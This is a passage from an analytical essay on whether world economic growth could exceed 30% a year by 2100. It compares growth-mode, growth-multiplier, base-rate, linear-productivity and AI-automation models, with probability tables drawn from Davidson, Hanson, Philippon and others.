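A transition counts as explosive only if growth afterward exceeds 30% a year. If growth starts at 3% a year, output has to double about nine times as fast to reach that rate, and if it starts at 2%, about thirteen times as fast. Most past transitions sped up growth by a much larger factor.

| Transition | Speed-up, preferred version | Speed-up, four exponentials |
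|---|---|---|
| Animal brains to hunting | 158 times | 147 times |
| Hunting to farming | 239 times | 270 times |
| Farming to industry | 147 times | 15 times, then 3.9 times |

The preferred version has three speed-ups, all well above the threshold. In the sum of four exponentials, repeating the first step towards industry from today's 3% would give growth of about 55% a year, and repeating the second would give only 12%. Growth in Roodman's series, which doesn't depend on fitting modes, averaged 0.08% a year from 5000 BCE to 1500 and 2.3% from 1820 to 2019. This speed-up is about thirtyfold, more than three times the threshold.

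Erdil thinks it "highly unlikely" that a new mode would be less than three times as fast as the present one, so he treats sustained growth above 10% a year as roughly equivalent to a transition. He calls 30% growth in a single year a stricter requirement and lowered his forecast to allow for it, but he does not give a separate probability for that step.

Laplace's rule of succession, which Sevilla and Erdil present before modifying it, gives a rough estimate. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The rule gives an 80% chance of another large speed-up if three out of three past trials produced one, and 67% if three out of four did.

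| Assumption about modes | Transition by 2100 | Large enough to be explosive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto lengths | 7% | 80% | 6% |
| Exponential lengths | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Exponential lengths, industry arriving in two steps | 28% | 67% | 19% |
| Characteristic length of 8 or 9 doublings | nearly 100% | 80% | about 80% |

Splitting industry's arrival into two steps has little effect on the final probability because it makes two changes that nearly cancel. It adds a completed mode of only 3.2 doublings, which makes transitions more frequent, but it also adds a speed-up that was too small to count.

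The speed of the transition also matters, because a new mode raises growth gradually. In Hanson's model, growth is halfway between the old rate and the new one when the two modes are equal in size. Starting from 3%, the new mode would have to be about seventeen times as fast for growth to reach 30% at that point. If the transition was as gradual as industry's, a fifteenfold speed-up would reach 30% six or seven years later, so if the modes became equal in size in the late 2090s, growth would not reach 30% this century. A sixtyfold speed-up would reach 30% about eleven years before the modes were equal.

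When Finney reposted Hanson's essay, he asked how its forecast fitted with another of Hanson's papers, which argued that the world economy is slow to absorb even very broadly useful technologies. If that paper is right, a single invention is unlikely to cause a jump of this size quickly. The earlier transitions don't show whether one could, because farming and industry both took centuries to spread, and a change that was quick for a farming economy would take all the time left before 2100.

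## Restarting acceleration from today's growth, or using only the base rate of past accelerations

Besides using growth modes, a forecaster can replace the original curve in two other ways. The first keeps the historical tendency for growth to speed up as output rises and discards only the curve's estimate of today's growth rate. The second uses only how often growth has sped up before, without trying to explain it.

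### The growth multiplier model

Roodman's fitted model gives a median growth rate of 7.1% for 2020, about twice the rate at which the world had been growing, because it treats each recent shortfall as a separate accident and returns to the curve at once. Davidson's alternative, the growth multiplier model, takes the latest growth rate as the new normal and changes it only as the economy gets larger. It works like this:

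1. Divide history into periods in which GWP grew by the same factor, r. If r is 2, the record from 5000 BCE to 2019 contains 15 periods, each one doubling long.
2. Calculate the average growth rate in each period.
3. Divide each period's growth rate by the one before. The result is a growth multiplier. Growth in 2000–2019 was 1.19 times as fast as in 1977–2000, so the latest multiplier is 1.19. The average is about 1.4.
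4. Draw one of these past multipliers at random and apply it to the latest growth rate. If growth was 4% and the draw is 1.25, growth in the next period is 5%, and output doubles by about 2033.
5. Repeat until growth passes 30%, then run the whole simulation again many times to get a probability for each date.

The draws can be weighted towards recent history. Davidson prefers a discount of 0.9, so an observation loses a tenth of its remaining weight each time output doubles after it. An observation from 1940 then has 73% of the weight of one from 2000, while one from 1820 has 53% and one from 3000 BCE has 23%.

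The model also adds each multiplier it draws to the list for later draws, because five more periods of slowing growth in a simulated future would be good evidence that the sixth will be slow too. Roodman's model makes no such adjustment. Even if output stayed flat for a million years, it would still predict that growth was about to take off.

With r at 1.6 and the discount at 0.9, the median date for explosive growth is 2093. There is a 10% chance of it by 2036, a 70% chance by 2200 and about a 15% chance that it never happens. The probability by 2100 is therefore a little over one half, compared with more than 90% on the original curve. Without adding the drawn multipliers to the list, the chance that it never happens falls to zero, but the median moves by only three years.

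Davidson attributes 30 to 50 years of the delay to starting from actual growth, and about ten more to the discount. The first part is so large because the original curve skips the slowest stretch of the acceleration. Suppose growth rises smoothly by 40% with each doubling of output, which makes the scale effect (B) 0.49. The equation for the accelerating-growth curve then gives

years to go from growth rate g to growth rate h = (1 ÷ B) × (1 ÷ g − 1 ÷ h)

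where g and h are instantaneous rates. Going from 3.1% a year to 7% takes 37 years. Going from 7% to 30% takes only 23 more.

### The latest figure for world growth

In October the International Monetary Fund (IMF) raised its forecast of world growth in 2026 by 0.1 percentage points, to 3.1%, because economies benefiting from AI investment had offset those hurt by the conflict in the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Also in October, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.4% in 2027, according to 后's *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (2026). It forecast growth in the advanced economies of 2.1% in 2026 and 1.8% in 2027.

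The next table applies the smooth version of the model, with no random draws, to different starting rates in 2026.

| World growth now | Years until growth reaches 30% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 96 | 2122 |
| 2.5% | 76 | 2102 |
| 3.1% | 60 | 2086 |
| 3.5% | 52 | 2078 |
| 4.0% | 45 | 2071 |

With a starting growth rate below about 2.5%, the date falls after 2100. Random draws make the dates later because a draw that slows growth also makes the slow growth last longer.

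When growth is near 3%, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point moves the forecast date by about two years. The IMF's October revision would move it by less than this rule implies, because the model uses average growth over the latest period, which lasts about 14 years when r is 1.6 and growth is 3.5%. Whether growth rises at all matters much more. If it stays at 3.1%, the forecast date will always be 60 years away. The same calculation from 3.5% growth in 2019 would have given 2071.

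The 10% chance of explosive growth by 2036 already looks too high. In the simulations, the first randomly drawn growth rate applies from 2019 until output has grown by a factor of 1.6. At 3.1% a year, output reaches that level in 2034, and growth would then have to rise tenfold in a single step to pass 30% by 2036.

### Settings that push the median past 2100

Davidson reports the median date for 28 combinations of r and the discount.

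| Growth in output per period (r) | No discount | Discount 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2071 | 2072 | 2075 | 2081 | 2090 | 2100 | 2105 |
| 1.6 | 2084 | 2088 | 2093 | 2105 | 2130 | 2173 | 2274 |
| 1.3 | 2087 | 2096 | 2108 | 2130 | 2170 | 2282 | 3756 |
| 1.1 | 2073 | 2084 | 2098 | 2116 | 2141 | 2182 | 2228 |

Half of these medians fall after 2100. Davidson would discard most of the late ones because he distrusts values of r below 1.5. Output sometimes grows by a factor of 1.5 between consecutive ancient entries, so the data can't show how growth changed over smaller steps. Short periods also capture booms and recessions, which cancel out in reality but not in a model that draws each change independently.

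That leaves r at 1.6 or 2, and at his preferred discount the choice between them moves the median by 18 years. Growth was slower in 2010–2019 than in 2000–2010, which the longer periods don't show. A large part of the difference may therefore come from a single decade, which is a weak basis for a forecast for the 2090s.

Davidson also rejects discounts of 0.8 or lower because he thinks they give overwhelming importance to the last 50 years. That seems too strong for 0.8 itself, which gives roughly half of the total weight to the three latest doublings of output, going back to about 1960. A forecaster who thinks the demographic transition changed how growth works could reasonably want that much weight on recent data. With a discount of 0.8 and r at 1.6, the median would be 2130.

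Doubts about the ancient figures matter much less here than they did for the original curve. Leaving out everything before 1300 moves the median from 2093 to 2089, while the same cut delayed the original curve's forecast by 55 years. Starting the series later delays the median, to 2117 with a 1600 start and 2302 with an 1800 start. If Davidson uses only the data before 1600, the median is 2166. The forecast of explosive growth this century therefore depends on including the industrial speed-up among the changes that could happen again.

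### How much of the shortfall to keep

Davidson trusts this model more than Roodman's as an outside view, but he thinks it overcorrects. In the growth multiplier model, a spell of slow growth lowers every later growth rate in the same proportion, forever. A more realistic model would let the effect fade:

this period's shock = ε × last period's shock + a new random shock

Setting ε to 0 gives Roodman's treatment, and setting it to 1 gives something close to the growth multiplier model. Davidson expects the truth to lie in between but did not build a model with an intermediate ε. The median of such a model would presumably fall between 2043 and 2093, if acceleration resumes at all.

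Neither model includes a reason for acceleration to resume. If it stopped because higher output no longer increased the population, it can't restart until higher output can increase labour in some other way, and a forecaster has to add that wait to the predicted date. In Davidson's example, a three-decade wait moves the median from about 2082, in a version without the discount, to about 2110.

### The ignorance story

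A forecaster may not trust any of these explanations, a position Davidson calls the ignorance story. On this view, we don't know why growth rose so much over ten thousand years, or why income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, so we can't say whether growth will rise again or how long the steady growth will last. Someone who holds this view should give some weight to explosive growth, some to steady growth, and some to patterns that neither trend suggests.

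Davidson thinks that anyone who believes growth has risen in steps should take this view. Hanson's dates for the next step depend on a regular pattern, and two or three steps are too few to establish one. But ruling out another step requires a reason why the steps would stop. Being unable to imagine a cause is not enough, because people in 1600 could not have imagined the factories that raised growth after 1800.

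He gives a similar answer to the objection that 30% growth is far higher than anything the world has seen. In 1750, growth had never been above 0.3%, and the same reasoning would have ruled out 3%. This is a fair reply to the claim that explosive growth is impossible, but it considers only the occasions when the cautious forecast failed. If someone had predicted, at the start of each of the last 15 doublings of output, that growth would not pass the next tenfold threshold before the doubling was over, they would have been wrong only twice.

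### A chance of acceleration in every doubling

Christiano turned this attitude into a rule in his exchange with Garfinkel. He thinks accelerations come more or less at random, on a timescale set by how fast the economy is growing. So he says a forecaster should assign a significant chance of an acceleration to each doubling of output, then adjust for what is known about the present. He would give stagnation a higher probability than the rule suggests, because growth has been slowing for decades.

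The rule doesn't set the size of an acceleration, so applying it to explosive growth requires choosing one. Tenfold is convenient because 30% is ten times 3%. Davidson's dates for growth passing 0.03%, 0.3% and 3% give two completed tenfold rises, and Roodman's series shows roughly how many doublings each took.

| Rise in growth | Dates | Years | Doublings of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% to 0.3% | 5000 BCE to 1400 | 6,400 | 6.5 |
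| 0.3% to 3% | 1400 to soon after 1900 | about 500 | 3.7 |
| 3% to 30% | soon after 1900 to 2026, incomplete | about 120 | 5.3 so far |

At 3.1% growth, output will double another 3.3 times by 2100. If the third rise took as many doublings as the first, growth would pass 30% by the early 2050s, and if it took as many as the second, growth should have done so by about 2000.

Christiano's rule treats the timing as random. The record contains two tenfold rises in 15.5 doublings. With the method Erdil used for growth modes, the chance of another within 3.3 doublings is

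1 − (15.5 ÷ 18.8)² = 32%

If growth averages 2% until then, output doubles only 2.1 times and the chance is 23%. The formula uses only the number of rises and the total number of doublings, so the result is not affected by how imprecisely we know when growth passed 0.3% or 3%.

### What two or three events can show

Two events give a very imprecise estimate of the rate. Under the same method, the middle 80% of plausible values runs from a 3% to a 22% chance per doubling, which means a probability of 11% to 56% by 2100. The 32% is an average over that range.

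Counting a third acceleration doesn't raise the probability much. Growth before 5000 BCE was well below 0.03%, so a forecaster could count its rise past that level as the third. If the record starts in 10,000 BCE, this adds one event but only a third of a doubling, and the probability by 2100 rises to 43%. If the record starts two million years ago, with the roughly nine doublings that Hanson's population figures imply, the probability is 31%.

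The base rate is informative only if the risk of another acceleration per doubling has stayed roughly constant. If it has, probabilities of 1% and 95% are both hard to defend. The data can't show whether it has. Based on the two earlier accelerations alone, there was a 43% chance of going the next 5.3 doublings without a third. The lack of one since 1900 is therefore consistent with an unchanged risk, but it is also what we would expect if the accelerations were over.

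### Why steady decades count for more in doublings

The 120 years since growth passed 3% are less than 2% of the time since 5000 BCE, but they contain about a third of the doublings. A forecaster can therefore treat the period as a brief pause when measuring time in years, but has to count it as a large part of the record when measuring in doublings. In the example above, including the period lowers the probability of a tenfold rise within the next 3.3 doublings from 43% to 32%.

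Davidson compares the recent slowdown with earlier ones in the same way. By "slowdown" he means any stretch in which growth stopped rising.

| Slowdown | Length in years | Increase in GWP | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1,200 | 1.7-fold | 0.8 |
| 1200–1400 | 200 | none | 0 |
| 1970–2020 | 50 | 5.4-fold | 2.4 |

The latest slowdown has lasted the fewest years but by far the most doublings of output. It has lasted even more doublings in the leading economies, whose output has grown 10- to 15-fold since about 1900 without a clear acceleration in growth. Davidson takes this as weak evidence that something systematic is holding growth back, so the recoveries from earlier slowdowns are not a strong reason to expect another recovery. But he thinks the length in years matters too, because plagues and the reigns of bad rulers last about as many years whether the economy is growing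 quickly or slowly.

Another acceleration by 2100 is likely enough to take seriously only if time is measured in doublings. In calendar time, two tenfold rises in about 7,000 years give only a 2% chance of another in the next 74. A forecaster who counts doublings to get the higher figure must also count them when weighing the last century, and so can't dismiss it as too short to matter.

### A probability, or a refusal to rule it out

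The choice between 2% and 32% depends on how accelerations arise, so a forecaster who claims to know nothing about that has no grounds for choosing. Measuring in doublings fits the record better than measuring in years, since the two completed rises differ by a factor of less than two in doublings and about 13 in years. But that comparison also relies on just two events.

Christiano summed up what history implies about a coming acceleration as "maybe, maybe not", without claiming a precise probability. He said this would stay the same even if Garfinkel were right on every point they disputed. He thought the conclusion was important because many people start from a strong assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. Garfinkel largely agreed that his own messier account of history leads to ignorance, and thought this might well be the right response.

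Ignorance is therefore a reason not to rule out explosive growth, and equally a reason not to expect it with confidence. Anyone making a decision still needs a probability, and something like 30% is reasonable for a forecaster who measures time in doublings of the economy and assumes that the chance of an acceleration is the same in each doubling. The forecaster has added both of these assumptions about growth.

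Davidson's estimate shows how much a theory can change the estimated chance of explosive growth. He puts that chance at about 2% this century if AI that can replace workers doesn't arrive, although he thinks 5% to 10% would be reasonable. This isn't directly comparable to the base rate, which doesn't assume that such AI fails to arrive. But his estimate is low mainly because he has a theory of what drove past accelerations and expects no other technology to have the same effect.

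## Testing the forecast against curves of steady, linear or slowing growth

Most economists who project the world economy to 2100 do not expect explosive growth. Their curves are based on much better data than any curve fitted to ancient output, and a forecaster who gives up the accelerating-growth model could adopt one of them. The chance of explosive growth by 2100 would then be practically zero, unless a faster growth mode begins before then.

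### Steady growth

US income per person has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, and the Great Depression was the only major interruption. At 2% a year, income per person in 2100 would be 4.3 times its 2026 level.

Standard projections of world output build in this trend. Most of those Davidson examined assume that technology improves at a constant percentage rate and take future labour supply from United Nations population projections. The models calculate only how much capital people accumulate. If the workers and technology stay the same, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so investment alone can't sustain growth. In the long run, income per person depends on the assumed rate of technical progress. These projections are therefore not independent evidence that growth will stay steady.

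Climate economists need long-run projections of growth to estimate future damage, and they have begun to state the uncertainty in them explicitly. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* uses a set of projections that covers about 300 years and gives a range for population and output. These projections replace five scenarios the US government had relied on, which critics thought too narrow.

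Davidson also reports the most comprehensive expert survey he could find. The mean forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. All the experts thought it 90% likely that average growth would be below 5%. Normal distributions fit their answers well and would put the chance of explosive growth far below 1%, although the answers themselves are compatible with a chance as high as 9%.

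The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. The organisers showed them growth figures for 1900–2000, but nothing about the longer acceleration or what might restart it. They also did not ask about outcomes that the experts considered less than 10% likely.

A question about average growth also tells us little about the last years of the century. If output per person grew at 2% for 77 years and then at 30% for three, the average over the 80 years would be 2.9%, which is within one standard deviation of the experts' mean. Growth of 2% for 70 years and then 30% for a decade would bring the average to just above 5%. Few of the experts probably had a late explosion in mind, but their answers don't rule one out.

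### The exact value that constant growth needs

Economists have found it surprisingly hard to explain why growth should stay constant. In many models, technology A improves according to

growth rate of technology = c × number of researchers × A^(φ − 1)

where c is a constant and φ describes how existing technology affects further discovery. If the number of researchers is fixed, growth is constant only when φ is exactly 1. Above 1 it accelerates towards infinity, and below 1 it falls towards zero.

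Existing inventions help researchers make new ones, but researchers also use up the easiest discoveries first. As Davidson argues, there is no obvious reason for these effects to cancel exactly. The economist Robert Solow said of a similar model that "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. In 2007 Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models needs some exact condition like this to produce steady growth, though in some models the condition is reasonable.

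The problem is less serious for a forecast that ends in 2100. If growth is 2% now and the number of researchers stays fixed, growth in 2100 would be 1.7% with φ at 0.9 and 2.3% with φ at 1.1. A value near 1 is therefore enough to keep growth nearly steady for several generations. But such a value is hard to reconcile with the rising number of researchers, which should have made growth much faster.

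Some economists have looked for a force that returns growth to a steady rate when it drifts. In a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, research has increasing returns, but the profits attract new firms, which spread the research effort more thinly. The model implies that the number of firms must grow faster than the population and that a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. Davidson finds both implausible. He still gives about a 20% chance that some mechanism will keep growth exponential until 2100, though he isn't sure what it would be.

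### Slowing growth as population growth ends

If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Growth can then stay constant only while the number of researchers keeps growing. In the simplest version,

growth rate of technology = growth rate of researchers ÷ (1 − φ)

Davidson used the pessimistic estimate for American research, a φ of −2.1, in explaining the end of acceleration. At that value, the number of researchers has to grow by 3.1% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, and *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) takes a semi-endogenous perspective.

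These models explain steady growth in the twentieth century without assuming a lucky value of φ, because population grew roughly exponentially. The same explanation implies that growth will slow once population stops growing and the share of people in research can't rise much further. If the number of researchers stopped growing today, technology growth in the example would fall from 1% to 0.3% by 2100.

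Much of the recent growth came from changes that can't continue indefinitely. Davidson cites an estimate by John Fernald and Charles Jones that the rising share of people in research accounts for 58% of US growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. If both gains ended and everything else continued, 2% growth would fall to about 0.4%. Peter Kruse-Andersen's semi-endogenous projection gives average growth in income per person of 0.45% a year up to 2100, even before allowing for slower population growth.

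The assumption that ideas are getting harder to find may be wrong. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, report that American firms now obtain more patents for a given research effort. They also find that the relationship between a firm's patents and its productivity has held fairly steady, while the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since one patent can be worth thousands of others. But if the finding is right, something other than a shortage of ideas is slowing growth, and a formula based on the number of researchers may misestimate the size and timing of the slowdown.

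### A turning point around 1973

Another view is that the accelerating curve describes the past well, but its explosion date is a sign that the acceleration must end. Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, fits such curves to lists of major turning points in natural and human history. One list, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil made famous, runs from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. The frequency of its turning points follows 2.054 ÷ (2029 − year) almost perfectly, which gives an explosion date of 2029. A second list, by the physicist Alexander Panov, gives 2027.

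Korotayev thinks the two dates indicate an inflection point, after which the pace of development slows, and he does not expect an explosion on either date. World population began to leave its accelerating curve in the early 1970s, and he puts the change from acceleration to slowing in 1973 for both population and world output.

The formula's close fit to the lists adds little to the case, because anyone who divides recent history more finely than the remote past will produce a similar pattern of shrinking intervals. Korotayev himself has many complaints about how the compilers chose and dated their events. According to the formula, the wait for the next turning point is always about half the time left before 2029. Taken literally, this means that by 2026 turning points of this importance would arrive every year and a half.

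The slowdown in population and output is much better evidence. It supports Korotayev's claim that the old acceleration has ended, which also follows from the demographic transition. But an inflection point in 1973 doesn't show that acceleration could never start again.

### Equal amounts instead of equal percentages

Growth may never have been exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) finds that total factor productivity rises by equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technology.

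Since 1947, US productivity has risen each year by about 2.45% of its 1947 level. This was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1.2% once productivity had doubled in the late 1980s. The much-discussed productivity slowdown is then just the percentage growth rate falling as the same yearly gain is added to a larger total.

Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to productivity from 1947 to 1983, when both fit about equally well, and extended them to 2019. Actual productivity stayed close to the line and fell far below the exponential. He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating the trend each year. The exponential model did worse in every country, with average errors 30% to 60% larger. A straight line also fits Taiwan's productivity, which rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017.

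Income per person still curves upwards in this model, because better technology makes more machines worth installing. If capital earns 30% of income, output per hour eventually grows about 1.43 times as fast as productivity. Extending Philippon's line gives growth in output per hour of 1.2% in 2026 and 0.7% in 2100. In *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016) compared linear and exponential models of income per person itself for 18 mature economies from 1960 to 2013. Their results also cast doubt on exponential growth.

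*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Philippon for not reporting how probable each model makes the data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, make a comparison of this kind for the United States, using data from 1890 to 2022 without the war years 1942–1946. Both of their models let the trend drift over time. The comparison works as follows:

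1. In each year, estimate the current trend from the data up to that year.
2. Simulate the range of productivity levels that each model expects ten years later.
3. Score each model by how probable it made the actual level, and add up the logarithms of the scores.
4. Turn the difference in scores into a weight for each model, starting with only 10% on the additive one. The conversion is deliberately cautious, so that a short lucky run doesn't decide the result.

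The weight on the additive model stays near 10% until about the 1970s, then rises to nearly 100%, apart from a dip in the 2000s. It makes sense that the shift came late, because linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart when growth is slow, and the jump in the 1930s looked exponential for a while.

The additive model also does better when Jones and colleagues compare only the central forecasts, with a typical ten-year error of 0.26 against 0.40. This check matters because part of a model's score depends on how well it predicts the size of random shocks, so the result could have come from the treatment of noise. The additive model does better in most of the 23 countries too, though the exception is Ireland in the text and Greece in the table of errors. The result for China is ambiguous.

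Jones and colleagues also test which model better explains professionals' forecasts. They use ten-year forecasts of output per hour from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, made between 1992 and 2022, and forecasts from the White House Council of Economic Advisers going back to 1970. After converting these into productivity forecasts, they find that the additive model explains the survey forecasts with a probability close to one. It explains the White House forecasts nearly as well until the unusually optimistic ones of 2017–2021. The additive model also predicted actual productivity better than the professionals did, especially between 2010 and 2020.

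The professionals may not believe in linear growth, since someone who expects exponential growth but lowers the rate after each disappointment will produce similar ten-year forecasts. The straight line has needed fewer revisions since the Second World War, which is good evidence for using it over a decade or two. Its record over 74 years is much worse because of the breaks.

Linear productivity growth is also hard to reconcile with the research models. Jones and colleagues suggest that φ is close to zero, which gives equal annual gains if research effort is constant. But research effort has been growing, so the gains should have been growing too. If it took more and more researchers just to keep the gains equal, productivity will fall below the straight line when their number stops rising.

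### The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line can't describe several centuries of productivity, so Philippon joins several lines together. He uses British income per person to estimate productivity before 1890.

| Break | Annual gain before | Annual gain after | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1650 | none | 0.35% | Cottage industry and longer working hours |
| About 1830 | 0.2% | 0.82% | The second wave of industrialisation |
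| About 1930 | 1.0% | 3.26% | Widespread use of electricity and the combustion engine |

The gains are percentages of the productivity level at the time of the break. Philippon has no figures for hours worked around the first break, so it may not have been technological. The last break could fall anywhere between the late 1920s and the Second World War.

Philippon suggests that a new break has a 0.5% to 1% chance of occurring each year, which implies a 31% to 52% chance of at least one by 2100. Three breaks since 1600 give a rate of about 0.7% a year, within that range. But the British series has annual figures from 1252 and shows almost no growth before the seventeenth century. Counting from 1252 lowers the rate to 0.4% a year and the chance of at least one new break by 2100 to 25%.

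A break like the earlier ones would not bring explosive growth. The largest, in the 1930s, raised productivity growth to 3.26% a year, or about 4.7% for output per hour once capital had caught up. Growth of 30% would require productivity to grow by about 20% a year, six times the 1930s rate. Growth would also start slowing immediately after the break, because productivity would rise by the same amount each year from an ever higher level. The next table shows what this would mean by 2100 if hours worked per person don't change.

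| Assumption from 2026 | Average growth per person | Output per person in 2100 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 2.0% | 4.3 |
| Linear productivity, no break | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Linear productivity, 1930s-sized break in 2026 | 2.4% | 5.8 |
| Kruse-Andersen's slowing growth | 0.45% | 1.4 |

Even if the largest break on record happened again immediately, average growth for the rest of the century would be only slightly above the usual 2%.

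The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* finds the recent evidence for linear growth compelling but objects to the random breaks in Philippon's model. Growth has accelerated over the long run, so breaks should have become larger and more frequent, but the model gives them a constant probability and has no theory of their size. Breaks did get larger, with the last about four times as large as the one before. If the next were four times as large as that, output per hour would grow by about 19% a year, still well short of 30%. The timing fits the objection less well. The first two gaps between breaks were about 180 and 100 years, and if the next had shrunk in proportion, to about 56 years, a break would have come in about 1986.

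### Whether these curves can exclude a new regime

None of these curves could have predicted the breaks in its own record. Jones and colleagues note that neither of their models could have predicted the change of the 1930s, and both gave forecasts for the 1950s that were too low. Someone in 1933 who extended Philippon's earlier line to 2019 would have predicted less than half the productivity that his later line reaches. Breaks are also hard to recognise when they happen. By Philippon's account, a statistician living through the 1830 break would not have detected it until about 1850.

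A curve that fits growth since 1950 well is therefore useful for forecasting if the present regime continues, but it provides very little evidence about how long the regime will last. The standard projections assume that it continues, and the semi-endogenous models assume that people keep doing the research. Philippon himself finds it hard to imagine exponential growth in services "short of a true AI revolution".

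These curves can still lower the probability of a new regime if the risk depends on how many times output doubles. Suppose output per person worldwide followed the linear path without a break, and population rose to about 10.2 billion. World output would then double only 1.3 times by 2100, rather than 3.3 times at 3.1% growth. Erdil's method for growth modes would give a 9% chance of a transition instead of about 20%, and the base rate of past tenfold accelerations would give 15% instead of 32%. With Kruse-Andersen's slower growth, the figures would be 6% and 9%. Poorer countries catching up would add some doublings and raise all these probabilities. If new regimes arrive at a constant rate per calendar year, as in Philippon's model, slow growth does not change their chance of arriving.

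## Deciding how much weight history keeps once AI is considered as a cause

Most of the curves so far extend a record of output without naming what would cause the next acceleration. Karnofsky's proposed cause was AI that can do people's work, and he argued in the Cold Takes note that the theoretical case for it would stand even if the historical fit failed. He is right that the equations don't depend on the fit, but forecasters also use history to decide how much to believe the equations, so a failed fit should lower their confidence in them somewhat.

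### When machines can do all the work

Take an economy in which output is proportional to

technology × machines^0.3 × labour^0.7

While only people can supply labour, doubling the machines raises output by only 23%.

Suppose that firms can buy robots that do any job as well as a person and more cheaply. Higher output can then increase the supply of labour again, as it did when more food meant more people. Doubling the machines and robots together doubles output. If robots also do the research, doubling them doubles research effort, which eventually raises technology by about 25% if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated. Output then rises 2.5-fold. An economy that reinvests a fixed share of its output now invests 2.5 times as much in a stock of machines and robots that is only twice as big, so the stock grows about 25% faster than before. The next doubling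 speeds up its growth again.

*Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 paper, gives the general condition. Let β be the combined exponent on everything the economy can accumulate, and let ρ be the exponent that links research effort to technology, which is 0.32 on Bloom's figures. Growth accelerates if

β + ρ > 1

Land and other fixed inputs can therefore account for up to 32% of output without stopping the acceleration. Davidson's version of Kremer's model gave the same limit for the centuries before 1880, because robots play the same role in the equations as a growing population did.

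Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth doesn't need improving technology. With technology fixed, output grows as fast as the economy can build AI workers, and growth passes 30% a year if each one costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost of enough computing to match a human brain at about $15,000, so investing 20% of output would be enough. The answer is sensitive to that cost, which assumes software as efficient as the brain. At $60,000 per AI worker, the economy would have to invest 53% of its output.

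Explosive growth may not require machines that replace people perfectly. In many of the models Davidson examined, it becomes plausible once some quantity of machinery, however large, can substitute for any worker. He gives more weight to models that divide work into tasks, and concludes that AI would have to speed up automation across a very wide range of production and research. Karnofsky thinks automating research alone would be enough.

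### What the theory takes from history

These calculations use recent figures for American research, capital and labour, so new estimates of output in 5000 BCE would not change them. Hanson also reached a high growth rate without using growth modes. In a 2001 paper, he added machine intelligence to an ordinary growth model, and the model's growth rate rose from 4.3% a year to roughly 40%.

The historical record matters when a forecaster chooses between models, which Davidson sorts into two families. In idea-based models, growth ultimately comes from research, and robots lead to explosive growth at realistic parameter values. In accumulation models, growth comes from building up capital and skills, and only some of these models predict explosive growth. Davidson gives the idea-based family about 80% of his weight, partly because it explains the long acceleration. He also favors it because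 it accounts for steady growth since 1900, and because studies of American growth attribute more of that growth to technology than to accumulation.

The historical record also provides the only evidence that a feedback like this has ever sped up a whole economy, since nobody has observed full automation. If larger populations once produced faster growth, as Kremer's comparison of isolated regions suggests, then the theory has held at least once outside twentieth-century conditions.

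The damage a failed fit does to the theory therefore depends on where the fit fails. If the curve stopped working because higher incomes no longer led to more births, the failure counts slightly in the theory's favour, because the theory implies it. If growth had never risen with population before 1500, the theory would lose its main historical example. Erdil and Besiroglu write that they would still find the basic picture persuasive, but they advise putting some weight on rival accounts in which institutions matter more than the size of the workforce.

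### Davidson's probability, with and without the historical fit

Davidson's main text gives only a lower bound. He puts the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time above 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth above one-third, so the chance of both is above 10%. An appendix gives his actual estimates:

- **AI arrives in time: 45%.** By 2080, AI can do any job that a top human worker could do remotely. This is a weighted average of 50% from a framework by his colleague Ajeya Cotra based on the cost of computing (70% of the weight), 45% from expert surveys (15%) and 15% from his own study of historical analogies (15%).
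- **AI tends to cause explosive growth: 80%.** He starts from his 80% weight on idea-based models, raises it to 90% because many other models agree, and takes off ten points because the models may not hold once machines can replace workers entirely.
- **No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it: 75%.**
- **Explosive growth happens without such AI: 2%.**

Multiplying the first three gives 27%. The 55% chance that AI doesn't arrive in time adds 1 percentage point, for a total of 28%, which Davidson rounds to 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this figure as conditional on advanced AI, but Davidson's conditional figure is 60%. He adds that on another day his total might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%. His total also refers to a stricter event than one year of GWP growth above 30%, because income per person has to grow that fast for more than a decade, starting before 2100.

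A failed fit would mainly affect the 80% and the 2%. The table shows the total for different sizes of that effect. It assumes, as Davidson's adjustment implies, that half of the weight outside the idea-based family belongs to models that also produce explosive growth.

| Effect of the failed fit | AI tends to cause explosive growth | Explosive growth without such AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Davidson's estimates) | 80% | 2% | 28% |
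| Weight on idea-based models falls to 50% | 65% | 2% | 23% |
| Same, with more allowance for unknown causes | 65% | 10% | 27% |
| Weight falls to 50%, and the deduction for new conditions doubles | 55% | 5% | 21% |
| No weight on idea-based models | 40% | 5% | 16% |

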